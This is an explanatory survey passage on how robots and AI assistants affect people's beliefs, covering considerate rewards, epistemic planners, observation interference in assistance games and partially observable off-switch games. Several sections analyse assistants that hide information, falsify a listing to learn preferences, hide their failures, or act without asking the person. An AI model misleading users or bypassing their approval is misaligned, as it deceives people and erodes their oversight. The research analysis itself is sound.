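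However, judging false beliefs only by their results is difficult in practice, because the robot must predict how people will use their beliefs, and a belief can affect decisions that nobody foresaw. McIlraith argues that epistemic side effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because people can see a broken vase and respond to it, but they cannot inspect someone else's beliefs. Even if false beliefs are harmful only through their results, a robot that cannot predict which ones will matter has good reason to avoid causing them unless there is good evidence that the person would approve, as the guest of honour at a surprise party probably would.

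The harder cases involve several people. Klassen and colleagues note that realistic settings may involve many people with conflicting objectives, so whether an epistemic side effect is good or bad often depends on whom one asks. If a robot accidentally reveals that an employee has applied for another job, the manager gains a true and useful belief at the employee's expense. Measuring the harm to each person would not settle whether the manager was entitled to know.

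## Rewarding an agent for protecting what others can do

A designer can include the person's later success in the kitchen robot's reward, which gives the robot a reason to leave the bowls where she will look for them. Klassen and colleagues built such a reward function by adapting a simpler method for avoiding physical side effects, and tested it in their simulated kitchen.

### A final payment for what comes next

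Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, imagined a robot that shares a kitchen with university students. The robot acts first and the students act once it has finished, following fixed habits that the robot can't influence. The robot earns its usual rewards while it works. When it finishes, leaving the kitchen in state $s'$, it also receives

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

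Each $V$ is a possible value function for whoever comes next, and $V(s')$ is the return that person could expect from the kitchen as the robot leaves it. $P(V)$ is the probability the robot assigns to that value function. The value functions can represent several people, or several things that one person might want. The weight $\alpha_2$ sets how much the others' returns count, and the weight $\alpha_1$ multiplies the robot's own rewards. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call these weights "caring coefficients".

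In one of their experiments, a robot without the extra reward took what it needed for a salad and left the fridge open. The remaining food spoiled, so the next agent could not cook. The extra reward prevented this. So did a simpler scheme, adapted from work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, in which the robot plans as if it will have to do the next agent's task itself. The simpler scheme sometimes failed when the next agent's abilities differed from the robot's, as they would if the robot always knew what was in the cupboards and a person could not see through the doors.

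A negative final reward can also give the robot an incentive never to finish. If each action has a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, working forever gives a total discounted reward of −100, so the robot does better by never finishing if the final penalty is larger than 100. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every action has a negative reward and at least one policy finishes the task, because the total reward for never finishing is then negative infinity. The epistemic experiments described below meet these conditions.

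### Her history and the true state

In *Be Considerate*, the state alone determines how well the next person does. Klassen and colleagues let the person see only part of the kitchen, while the robot still sees all of it. The robot therefore acts in an MDP, and the person acts after it in a POMDP with the same states.

Suppose the bowls are now in the right-hand cupboard. Fetching one takes her 10 actions if she goes straight there and 17 if she tries the corner cupboard first. With a reward of −1 per action, her return is −10 if she saw the robot move the bowls and −17 if she didn't. The kitchen is in the same state in both cases, so no single value of $V(s)$ is correct for both. Her history alone doesn't determine her return either. When she has seen nothing, her return is −17 if the robot moved the bowls and higher if it left them alone. Klassen and colleagues therefore use a value function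 with two arguments, $V(h,s)$, which Andrea Baisero and Christopher Amato defined in 2022. Her history $h$ determines what she will do, and the state $s$ determines what her actions lead to. The state here excludes her memory, which $h$ supplies.

The robot's reward for the step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ becomes

$$r' = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) & \text{if } s_{t+1} \text{ is not terminal}\\[4pt] \alpha_1\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, \mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\left[V(h,s_{t+1})\right] & \text{if } s_{t+1} \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

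A terminal state is one that ends the robot's task, and $h$ is everything the person observed while the robot worked. The robot does not know what she wants, so it averages over the value functions she might have. If she was out of the house, $h$ is empty, so the final reward depends only on how the robot leaves the kitchen, and Q-learning works as before. If she watched some of the work, two runs that end in the same state can earn different final rewards, so the robot has to track what she has seen as well as where everything is.

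The formula takes the distribution $P(V)$ as given. In their 2022 workshop paper, Klassen and colleagues suggested that the robot could construct it by simulation. If the robot can perform the same actions as the person and knows what she can see from each position, it can sample things she might want, learn how someone with her view would pursue each one, and record the returns. In their 2023 paper, they instead suggested inferring what people want from how they behave, using inverse reinforcement learning. Either way, the robot needs only the average of the distribution.

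### No credit for improvements

As it stands, the formula pays the robot for helping as well as for avoiding harm. It might rearrange the cupboards to suit the next person, which goes beyond avoiding side effects and may not be welcome. Klassen and colleagues describe a cap that removes this incentive by replacing the expected value in the final payment with

$$\min\left(\mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}[V(h,s_{t+1})],\; \mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}[V(\langle\rangle,s_0)]\right)$$

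where $s_0$ is the state in which the robot found the kitchen and $\langle\rangle$ is an empty history. Suppose her expected return was −12 when the robot arrived. If the robot's work lowers it to −15, the payment uses −15. If the work raises it to −9, the payment still uses −12.

This version caps the average, so a gain in one case can offset a loss in another. Suppose a rearrangement saves her 4 steps if she wants a plate and adds 4 if she wants a spoon, and both are equally likely. Her average return stays the same, so the robot's reward doesn't fall. *Be Considerate* caps each value function separately, so the gain doesn't count and the robot's reward reflects an average loss of 2. The difference matters more when the value functions belong to different people, because capping the average would let one person's gain offset another's loss.

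With either cap, the robot also has no incentive to correct a mistake the person made before it arrived. If she already believed the bowls were somewhere else, that mistake is reflected in her lower initial expected return, and the robot earns no reward for correcting her.

### Five experiments

In the experiments, the robot has to cook a meal in the oven and the person later needs the fridge. She can't see inside closed cupboards and doesn't see the robot at work. Each action reduces the reward of whoever takes it by 1. Klassen and colleagues compared three robots. The first had the new reward, with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 4.01$, and the second had only its original reward. The third had the extra reward too, but calculated it as though the person could see everything, so comparing it with the first shows what the robot gains by modelling her limited view.

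The first three experiments begin with utensils in the corner cupboard and dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both and may put them back in either cupboard. The person wants either utensils or dishes, and the robot considers the two equally likely. She expects to find each in its original cupboard.

- In A, she wants dishes. If they aren't where she expects, she tries the other cupboard.
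- In B, she wants utensils and searches in the same way.
- In C, she wants dishes but gives up after one cupboard, and the robot does not know this about her.
- In D, the floor is wet, which she can't see, and a sign in the middle of the kitchen warns of it. If the robot takes the short route over the sign, the sign falls, and she slips at a cost of 10.
- In E, the right-hand cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, she sees the food but not that it has expired. She goes over to eat it, which costs 3 for the detour and 5 for the illness.

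The table gives the change in her return that results from following each robot.

| Robot's reward | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes her return, given what she can see | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original reward only | −7 | 0 | −∞ | −10 | −8 |
| Includes her return, as if she saw everything | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −8 |

The entry −∞ means she could not complete her task. The robot with its original reward put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. The robot that assumed she saw everything put it all in the right-hand cupboard, which is easier for her to reach. This was nearly as good as putting each item back, and took her one extra step when she wanted utensils. In A to C, nearly all the benefit came from counting her return at all. In D and E, counting it made no difference until the robot also allowed for what she could not see, because a robot that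 assumes she can already see the wet floor and the contents of every cupboard has no reason to put up a sign or leave a door open.

Experiment C also shows that a robot can make the right choice with a wrong model. The robot expected her to search both cupboards, so it predicted that a misplaced dish would add 7 steps to her task. A misplaced dish would actually have stopped her altogether. The robot put the dishes back because saving her 7 steps was enough to justify the effort. With a smaller weight on her return, it would have left the dishes misplaced, and she would have had no plate.

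Klassen and colleagues designed these scenarios to illustrate properties of their method. They wrote the person's possible policies by hand and made every action's outcome certain. The results show that a reward that isn't defined in terms of beliefs can still lead an agent to protect them, but not how often it would do so in a real kitchen.

### What consideration costs the robot

In A and B, putting everything back costs the robot 4 more than the fastest plan, which is to put it all in the corner cupboard. The fastest plan costs the person 7 with probability one half, or 3.5 on average. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the robot does better to put things back when

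$$3.5\,\alpha_2 > 4, \quad\text{so}\quad \alpha_2 > \tfrac{8}{7} \approx 1.14$$

If the robot gave her time and its own equal weight, it would choose the fastest plan over putting things back, because its own certain loss of 4 is slightly more than her average loss of 3.5. For the robot to prefer putting things back, the designer has to choose to give her time more weight, which seems reasonable for a household robot.

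There is a third plan, the one chosen by the robot that assumed she saw everything.

| Where the robot puts things | Extra cost to the robot | Her average extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the corner cupboard | 0 | 3.5 |
| Everything in the right-hand cupboard | at least 2 | 0.5 |
| Each item in its original place | 4 | 0 |

Klassen and colleagues do not report what this middle plan costs the robot, but it must be at least 2. At their weight of 4.01, her average loss of 0.5 counts as about 2, and the robot still chose to put everything back at a cost of 4. If the middle plan costs exactly 2, the robot uses the corner cupboard for weights below 2/3, uses the right-hand cupboard for weights between 2/3 and 4, and returns each item only for weights above 4, so 4.01 would be just large enough. If the middle plan costs 4 or more, it is never worth choosing, and the robot's behaviour changes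 at a weight of 8/7.

The other two experiments are less sensitive to the weight. Walking round the sign leaves the robot 2 worse off and the person 10 better off, which is worthwhile at any weight above 0.2. Closing the cupboard takes the robot one action and saves her 8, so a weight of 1/8 is enough.

### Protection by ignorance

In experiment E, the robot keeps the person well by preventing her from learning that there is food. She would not have learned that the food has expired, much as the man in the earlier example learned that the mall was open but not that it was unsafe. The robot only closes a door it had to open for its own task, so it gives her no false belief. It also leads her to do what she would have done if she had known everything, which is to go to the fridge and leave the food alone. Whether withholding information has this effect could serve as a rough test of when it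 is acceptable.

However, the reward function does not apply that test. It compares the robot's estimates of her returns for a single visit to the kitchen. If she opens the cupboard herself the next day, eats the food and falls ill, the robot's reward will not change. A warning would have protected her on both days. The simulated robot could not speak, but if it could, and the penalty was 2 for a warning and 1 for closing the door, it would still close the door. It would do the same if she had another reason to want to know, such as returning the food to the shop, unless someone had included that reason in her value function.

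Closing the door is sensible for a robot that can do nothing else. But the method does not favour informing people over keeping them uninformed, so the agent generally chooses whichever is easier. A news app built on the same principle could hide bad news from its readers, a risk Klassen and colleagues warned about.

The method also has the opposite fault of ignoring false beliefs that never affect what the person does. It cannot easily represent a task whose only purpose is to find something out, such as checking where the dishes are before a party, because it includes the person's beliefs only through the actions they lead her to take.

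### When the robot doesn't know what she saw

The formula assumes that the robot knows $h$. In the experiments this was easy, since the person saw nothing while the robot worked. In a real kitchen she may have looked up at the right moment or may not, and the robot has to average over her possible histories too:

$$\mathbb{E}_{V,h}\left[V(h,s)\right]$$

The robot then holds a belief about what she believes, as a level-1 agent does in an I-POMDP. If it can also speak, it has to decide whether to say anything.

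The following figures are invented for illustration. The robot has moved the bowls and finished its work. If the person has a false belief about where they are, she will incur a penalty of 7. Telling her carries a penalty of 1, including the interruption. The robot can instead ask her where she thinks the bowls are, at a penalty of 0.2, and then tell her only if she is wrong. The chance that she saw the move is one half, and all the penalties count equally.

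- Silence costs 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 on average.
- Telling her costs 1.
- Asking first costs 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7.

The best choice depends on the probability $p$ that she saw the move. The expected loss is $7(1-p)$ for staying silent, 1 for telling her and $0.2 + (1-p)$ for asking.

| Probability that she saw | Silence | Tell | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
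| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.98 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.22 |

Silence is better than telling only when $p$ is above 6/7, or about 0.86. When the robot can also ask, silence is best only when $p$ is above 29/30. When $p$ is below 0.2, the robot should tell her without asking, since she almost certainly needs to know. An agent that is unsure what somebody has seen should therefore lean towards speaking, as long as the penalty for speaking is small compared with the harm from the mistake it prevents.

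A useful question has to reveal where she thinks the bowls are. "Do you know where the bowls are?" doesn't do this, because someone with a false belief will say yes just as confidently as someone who watched the robot. The robot would incur the 0.2 penalty for asking, learn nothing, and leave her average loss at 3.5.

### Planning with explicit beliefs

A robot needs a representation of what the person believes in order to reason about what to say. Klassen and colleagues set out three research challenges. The first is to build such a representation into methods for avoiding epistemic side effects, the second is to characterise when an agent should avoid one, and the third is to develop models of belief that fit how people actually think.

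They suggest epistemic planning for the first challenge. An ordinary planner looks for a sequence of actions that achieves a physical goal, such as having the bowls in the right-hand cupboard. An epistemic planner can also be given goals about what someone knows, such as "she knows that the bowls are in the right-hand cupboard". A designer can therefore make it a goal that she is well informed, whether or not this affects her return.

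*Beyond Static Assumptions* (Hu, Li and Xu, 2024) describes three main ways to build such planners. The first uses dynamic epistemic logic, which keeps a set of possible worlds and links those that an agent cannot tell apart. The designer has to specify how each action changes what agents can distinguish. The second stores each agent's beliefs in a database and translates the problem into an ordinary planning problem. Both become hard to compute as problems grow. The third, which the paper extends, works out each agent's beliefs from what that agent has been able to see.

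The planner builds on the justified-perspective model of 2023, which assumes that people believe what they see, and that they believe anything out of sight is as they last saw it unless they see evidence against this. To find out where the person thinks the bowls are, the planner goes back through the sequence of states to the last one in which she could see them. There they were in the corner cupboard, so the planner infers that she thinks they are still there. Nobody has to specify that moving the bowls while she is out causes a false belief. For a nested belief, the planner applies the same procedure to its own reconstruction of what another agent has seen. The time this takes grows only linearly with the depth of nesting.

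The assumption that unseen things stay put is wrong for a falling ball or a pedestrian behind a lorry. In Hu and colleagues' predictive version, agents extrapolate from what they have seen. In one example, a secret number rises by 1 at each step. Agent *a* truthfully tells agents *b* and *c* that it is 4 at time 1 and 6 at time 3. After *c* leaves the room, *a* lies to *b* at time 6, saying the number is 7 when it is 9. At time 7, *b* draws a line through the last two announcements and believes the number is about 7.33. Agent *c*, who missed the lie, correctly believes it is 10, and *b* can work out that *c* believes this.

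The planner solved nine such problems on a laptop, each in between a tenth of a second and nearly four minutes. The slowest required *c* to believe the right number while *a* held a false belief about what *c* believed. The designer can also change how agents extrapolate. In a test with three true announcements and one lie, an agent that followed the majority pattern kept the correct value of 12, whereas the standard rule gave 20.

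The model explicitly represents what each agent believes, which is part of what the first challenge calls for, but Hu and colleagues did not use it to avoid side effects. It leaves the second challenge to whoever writes the goals, and it only partly meets the third. The two assumptions plausibly describe people, but agents in the model never forget, and they believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Statements in the model are true, false or unknown, so a robot using it could not represent a fifty-fifty chance that the person saw the bowls move, or compare telling with asking as above.

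### A robot that chooses when to speak

Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, combined explicit beliefs with a choice of when to communicate. In their task, a person and a robot have to sort coloured cubes from two tables into two boxes, one for each table. The robot stays at the main table and can keep working there while the person is away. The person may walk to the other table to fetch a white cube.

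In the simplest case, there is one red cube on the main table, and the robot puts it in box 1 while she is away. As far as she knows, the cube might now be in box 1, in box 2, in the robot's hand or still on the table. When she returns, she can see that it is not on the table or in the robot's hand, so it must be in one of the boxes. If the boxes are transparent, she can see which one holds it, and the robot says nothing. If they are opaque, she can't put the white cube down until she knows which box is free. The robot's plan covers both things she might do next. If she asks, the robot answers, and if she waits, it tells her that box 2 is empty.

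If there is a second cube on the main table, the robot can also put the red cube in box 1 while the human is away, hold on to the yellow one, and place it in box 1 when she is back and watching. She knows that cubes from one table go together, so she can infer where the red cube is without being told. Shekhar and colleagues' earlier planner would have had the robot speak as soon as she returned. Under the new planner, the robot speaks only when she lacks information she needs, and it doesn't correct false beliefs that don't affect the task.

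That is one possible answer to the second challenge. It resembles the one built into the augmented reward, where a belief matters if it affects what the person is trying to do. This answer works for two partners with an agreed task, but it would not help a robot decide what to tell someone whose plans it doesn't know. It also doesn't resolve the question of harmless false beliefs.

Planning is slow because the possibilities multiply with each action the person might have missed. With two cubes, opaque boxes and at most two robot actions out of her sight, the planner took about 14 seconds. Three cubes took 16 minutes, and allowing four unseen actions raised this to about three and a half hours, with up to 14 possible worlds to consider at once. Shekhar and colleagues intend the planner for short face-to-face tasks. It also assumes that the person keeps track of every possible world and correctly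 rules some out when she returns, which few people would do with 14 worlds. Shekhar and colleagues had tested an earlier framework with users but had not yet reported a user study of this planner, so the third challenge remains open here too.

### Rules about certainty

A designer could give an agent a rule about beliefs instead of rewarding it for good outcomes. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that must make sure a person has what she needs before she leaves the house. The robot finds her, asks about her plans, learns that she is driving to see friends on a rainy day, and brings her keys and umbrella. If it were instead rewarded for delivering the right objects, and the weather usually predicted whether she wanted the umbrella, it could learn to guess and never ask.

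Christoffersen and colleagues start with a belief-space planner, which searches for actions that change the robot's beliefs as well as the world, such as going to look in a room. This planner is difficult to run on a real robot because it needs an up-to-date belief calculated from raw camera images. They therefore run it in advance in a simulator and train a neural network to imitate its plans using only the images and, in some versions, spoken-style instructions. The trained network has no separate component that calculates beliefs.

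They tested it on a scavenger hunt. The agent has to search several rooms for a hint, go to the marker it describes and make a guess that it can't take back. It fails if it hits a wall, guesses the wrong marker or guesses before it is certain. The trained network succeeded in more than 90% of trials, compared with at most 5% for agents trained by reinforcement learning with a detailed reward and more simulated experience. One of those agents found the hint nearly every time but never learned to use it. Similarly, the augmented reward could describe considerate behaviour correctly and still fail to produce it in a task much harder than the small kitchen.

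The comparison uses only one training run per method. The network was trained on buildings with three to six rooms, and its success rate fell from 80% of trials with eight rooms to 50% with twelve and 36% with eighteen. A network that imitates a planner also may not follow the rules that the planner follows by construction.

The rule they tested also concerns only the agent's own certainty. The scavenger hunt involves no people, so the experiment does not address the first or third challenge with respect to other people's beliefs. It does suggest how a designer could act on an answer to the second. A rule such as "do not leave until you are sure she knows where the bowls are" would protect her knowledge even when a mistake would not affect her. To follow it, the robot would need a model of her beliefs like those the epistemic planners provide, and none of these studies has yet combined such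 a model with such a rule.

Klassen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a sufficiently advanced language model might supply that missing model of a person, since a robot could ask it what that person would believe in a given situation. Such a model might reflect forgetting and faulty inference better than axioms do. But in the experiments by Beaumaster and Schrater described earlier, language models often repeated the same wrong answer about a player, so asking again did not expose the error.

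### Several people in the kitchen

The second challenge becomes harder when people's interests conflict. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) returns to the 2022 method and gives each person or group a separate weight. In its example, the robot, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses Alice's flowers, and she loses 20 points if anyone walks on them. A robot that gives her no weight tramples the flowers. At a weight of 1, it walks round them. At a weight of 10, it also builds a fence, which loses it 50 points and makes Bob take the longer way too.

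Building the fence is worthwhile only if the robot gives enough weight to Alice's loss. Keeping Bob off the flowers saves her 20, which is less than the 50 needed to justify the fence at a weight of 1 but counts as 200 at a weight of 10. The robot weights Bob's return equally with its own in every version, yet Bob ends up walking further because the robot gives Alice's return so much weight.

Alamdari and colleagues also mention rules that depend less on fixed weights, such as maximising the return of whoever would be worst off, giving more weight to people with lower returns, or letting a group's members vote. Their formulas use $V(s)$, which assumes that people's returns depend only on the state. Using a separate value $V_i(h_i,s)$ for each person $i$ would extend the formulas to beliefs, since people may have seen different things.

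Such an extension would still not settle whether the robot should tell the manager about the employee's job application. Suppose that telling the manager raises the manager's return by 5 and lowers the employee's by 8. The robot keeps quiet if the two returns have equal weight, but speaks if the manager's counts double. Under the rule that protects the worst-off person, the decision would depend on which of them was worse off to begin with.

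## Assistants that share our goals yet withhold information or act without asking

The kitchen robot had its own reward, and its designer had to decide how much weight to give the person's return relative to it. Even an assistant that has exactly her goals and no others can have good reasons to withhold information from her or to act before she has agreed, when each of them sees something that the other does not.

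### One reward, which only the person knows

An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out the best-known version in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The assistant has to learn what she wants from what she does, and she gains by acting in ways that make this clear. Early analyses assumed that both players saw the whole state. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, dropped this assumption. Their partially observable assistance game, or POAG, is a Dec-POMDP for a person $H$ and an assistant $A$ with one extra ingredient:

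$$(S, \{A_H, A_A\}, \{O_H, O_A\}, T, Z, \Theta, R, \gamma, b_0)$$

$\Theta$ is the set of things the human might want. One of them, $\theta$, is what she actually wants. It never changes, and the shared reward $R(s, a_H, a_A; \theta)$ depends on it. Only she knows $\theta$ at the start; the assistant does not. Finding an optimal joint policy for the two players can be as hard as solving any other two-agent Dec-POMDP, but the examples below are small enough to work out by hand.

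### What counts as interference

To ask whether a well-meaning assistant would ever reduce what she sees, one needs a way to compare observations. David Blackwell supplied it in the early 1950s. One source of information is less informative than another if somebody could imitate it by adding noise to the other, without knowing the state:

$$\hat{P}(\hat{o} \mid s) = \sum_{o} F(\hat{o} \mid o)\, P(o \mid s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

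Here $P$ describes the better source, $\hat{P}$ the worse one, and $F$ the noise, which must be the same in every state. For example, reversing a random quarter of the readings from the sensor that names the correct cupboard 80% of the time gives readings that are right 65% of the time. Anyone with the better sensor can therefore imitate the worse one, but no processing of the worse one's readings will make them right 80% of the time. Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way, because each contains information that the other lacks.

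An assistant's action is observation interference if another available action would have had the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but given the person a more informative observation. The definition excludes actions that reduce what the person sees as a by-product of useful work. It also excludes a robot closing a cupboard on expired food, because closing the door changes the state.

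In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors, on a remote machine. The installation succeeds half the time. The machine keeps no log by default, but the assistant can turn logging on first so that the person sees the outcome. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives them a shared reward of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without the log, running the experiment would average −0.5, so she doesn't run it and they get 0. With the log, she runs it only after a success, and they average 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures, whereas training on human ratings can reward an assistant for hiding them. More generally, Emmons and colleagues prove that when an assistant has no private information, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which it doesn't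 interfere with what the person observes.

### Hiding incompatible software

The answer changes once the assistant knows something the person doesn't. In another example, the person asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Of the ten versions, some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The list shows which versions are available, but only the assistant knows which are compatible, and all it can do is remove versions from the list. She then picks one, and they earn a reward of 1 if it is both available and compatible.

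The best policy is to remove every incompatible version. Whatever she picks from the rest will work, so they always earn a reward of 1. If every combination with at least one usable version is equally likely, as in the formal version of the example, someone who picked from the full list would succeed only about 53% of the time. Yet each removal is interference, since the assistant could have shown her the full list without penalty, and she could have deleted entries herself.

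Here, every optimal pair of policies has the assistant show the person less information. This seems to contradict a standard result about single decision-makers, which is that extra information never lowers the best return a person can expect, because she can always ignore it.

This is because the definition compares single actions. It treats "remove versions 3 and 7" as something the assistant might do whatever it knows, and such an action only deletes information. A policy, however, chooses what to remove based on compatibility. If she knows the policy, she can infer that any version on the list will work, much as a Hanabi player learns from a partner's choice of hint. She can no longer see which incompatible versions are available, but she learns which available ones are compatible. She could not have produced the shorter list from the full one, so by Blackwell's test it is not less informative.

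Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares whole policies, and prove that every POAG has an optimal pair without interference in this sense. The proof starts from an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy gives the human less information than it could. If the assistant instead gives her the better observation, she can add the missing noise herself before she acts, so she behaves exactly as before and they earn the same return. Because there are infinitely many policies, a chain of such improvements might never end, so the proof chooses, among the optimal policies, one that leaves her least uncertain about the state on average.

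Under the second definition, an assistant that knows a door is locked interferes with the user's observations by not trying the handle, because the user would learn that the door is locked by watching it try. Few people would call this hiding something.

### Learning from an altered choice

An assistant may also interfere to find out what its user wants. In Emmons and colleagues' example, the user chooses between two machines on a computing cluster. She cares a lot whether a machine uses graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little whether a CPU comes from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference. Later it must pick a GPU or a CPU machine for her, with 10 points at stake.

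Both of today's machines have CPUs and no GPUs, and the choice between them is worth only 1 point. If the listing is accurate, she picks her favourite CPU brand and earns the point, but the assistant learns nothing about her GPU preference. When all her possible preferences are equally likely, it later guesses right half the time, and the total averages 6 points. If the assistant instead alters the listing so that one machine appears to have GPUs, her choice reveals her GPU preference, which matters later. She then gets her favourite CPU brand only half the time, but the average total rises to 10.5.

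Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs. She would allow for the chance that a listed GPU is not there, and she could still make the same choice, since some of the listings are genuine. But most people would assume the list was accurate, and the assistant would be misleading them on purpose, which is hard to distinguish from deception.

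They could reach 10.5 without any alteration if she agreed to pick the first machine whenever she preferred GPUs, whatever the brands. This is an arbitrary code like those Hanabi agents develop, and it requires her to make choices she doesn't like. Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible. If she always picks what is best for her at the moment, every optimal pair in this example involves interference, by either definition.

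The assistant could instead ask her what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues argue that asking before each of many decisions would be cumbersome. In this example one question would be enough, because her preference never changes. Their argument is stronger when there are many preferences to learn.

### Summaries for people who make mistakes

The last incentive needs no private information on either side. It comes from a common model of human error, called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses option $a$ with probability

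$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta V(a)}$$

where $V(a)$ is the value she expects from it. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she makes fewer mistakes. At any level, she makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value.

Suppose that she has to run a command with one of two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4. At $\beta = 1$ her average return is

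$$4 \times \frac{e^4}{e^4+1} \approx 3.93$$

With the manual it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(7 \times \frac{e^7}{e^7+1} + 1 \times \frac{e}{e+1}\right) \approx 3.86$$

The difference comes from the cases in which the right setting is worth only 1. She gets these wrong 27% of the time after reading the manual and 2% of the time after reading the summary. The summary is less informative but leads to a better average, though this depends on how error-prone she is.

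| $\beta$ | Summary | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

The manual is better when $\beta$ is below about 0.77. Somebody who chooses almost at random needs to know when the stakes are high, because she takes more care then.

Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their model does not include this effect. The manual leads to a worse result only because it shows its reader when the choice hardly matters, and the model assumes that the reader then becomes careless. People may well misread long documents, but this calculation is not evidence that they do, and Emmons and colleagues did not test human subjects.

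### Choosing among five products

Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products to see how the incentives trade off. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees only the first attribute. The assistant sees the second attribute of some products and can hide a fixed number of products from her. She then chooses from the rest by Boltzmann's rule, using the attribute she can see. Hiding the products with the lowest second attributes passes on some of what the assistant knows, but it also removes products she may have had good reason to choose.

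Each setting had 30,000 trials. When the person choosing picked almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four products and so make the choice for her. As her choices improved, it did better to hide fewer. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the return, and the more it knew, the more it gained by hiding products. Exact calculations for the extreme cases show the same pattern. The table gives the average value of the chosen product.

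| Products hidden | Random chooser, assistant sees 2 attributes | Perfect chooser, assistant sees none | Perfect chooser, assistant sees 2 | Perfect chooser, assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

A perfect chooser here always takes the visible product with the highest first attribute. With such a person and two private observations, hiding one product gains only 0.02. If an assistant knew all five second attributes and could tell her their values, the pair would average about 1.48, which is better than any amount of hiding achieves.

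### What a free channel removes

Most of these assistants interfere because they cannot speak to the person. If the first assistant could say "version 3 will work", it would not need to shorten the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that with a free and unlimited channel from the assistant to the person, there is always an optimal pair in which the assistant never interferes. In the cluster example the assistant lacks information, so it needs a channel from the person to the assistant. With both channels, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never interferes by either definition, and the person can take what she sees at face value and choose whatever suits her at the moment.

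These theorems show only that such a pair exists. Other pairs may do equally well and still involve interference, and the shared reward doesn't favour the more open pair. The theorems also don't help when the person makes mistakes. In the manual example, the assistant has nothing private to tell her, so a channel makes no difference. Messages also take time to read, and people misunderstand them. For these reasons, Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text.

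### An assistant with an off switch

An assistant that shares a person's goals may also act without asking. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described an off-switch game in which an assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the assistant off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −4 to the person, and only she knows which. On average, acting at once and switching off are both worth 0, while waiting is worth 2 because she will allow the action only if it is good.

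The argument for waiting for a person to decide is weaker if she sometimes chooses badly. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) models this with one probability that she acts rationally and another for the assistant's belief about what she prefers. If the stakes are equal and an irrational person always picks the worse option, an assistant that is 90% sure of the right choice should not wait for someone who is right 80% of the time.

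*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the person fully rational but lets each player see only part of the state. In its File Deletion Game, the person wants to delete some files, and her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant has either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. She knows only the version, and the assistant knows only the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and the shared payoffs for running it are as follows.

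| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Their payoff averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She gives the same answers as before, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. The whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have refused if asked because the code might have been modern. Legacy code on version 2.0 fails under either plan, since she would have agreed to run it if asked.

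A player who knew both facts would average 2. If the assistant could tell her the type of code, it could then always ask, and the pair would also average 2.

### Who should decide

Garber and colleagues prove that if one player's observations add nothing to the other's, the better-informed player can make every decision, even if neither sees the whole state. The assistant can therefore always wait for the person to decide if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to wait if it knows everything the person knows. Their examples also show that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant wait less often.

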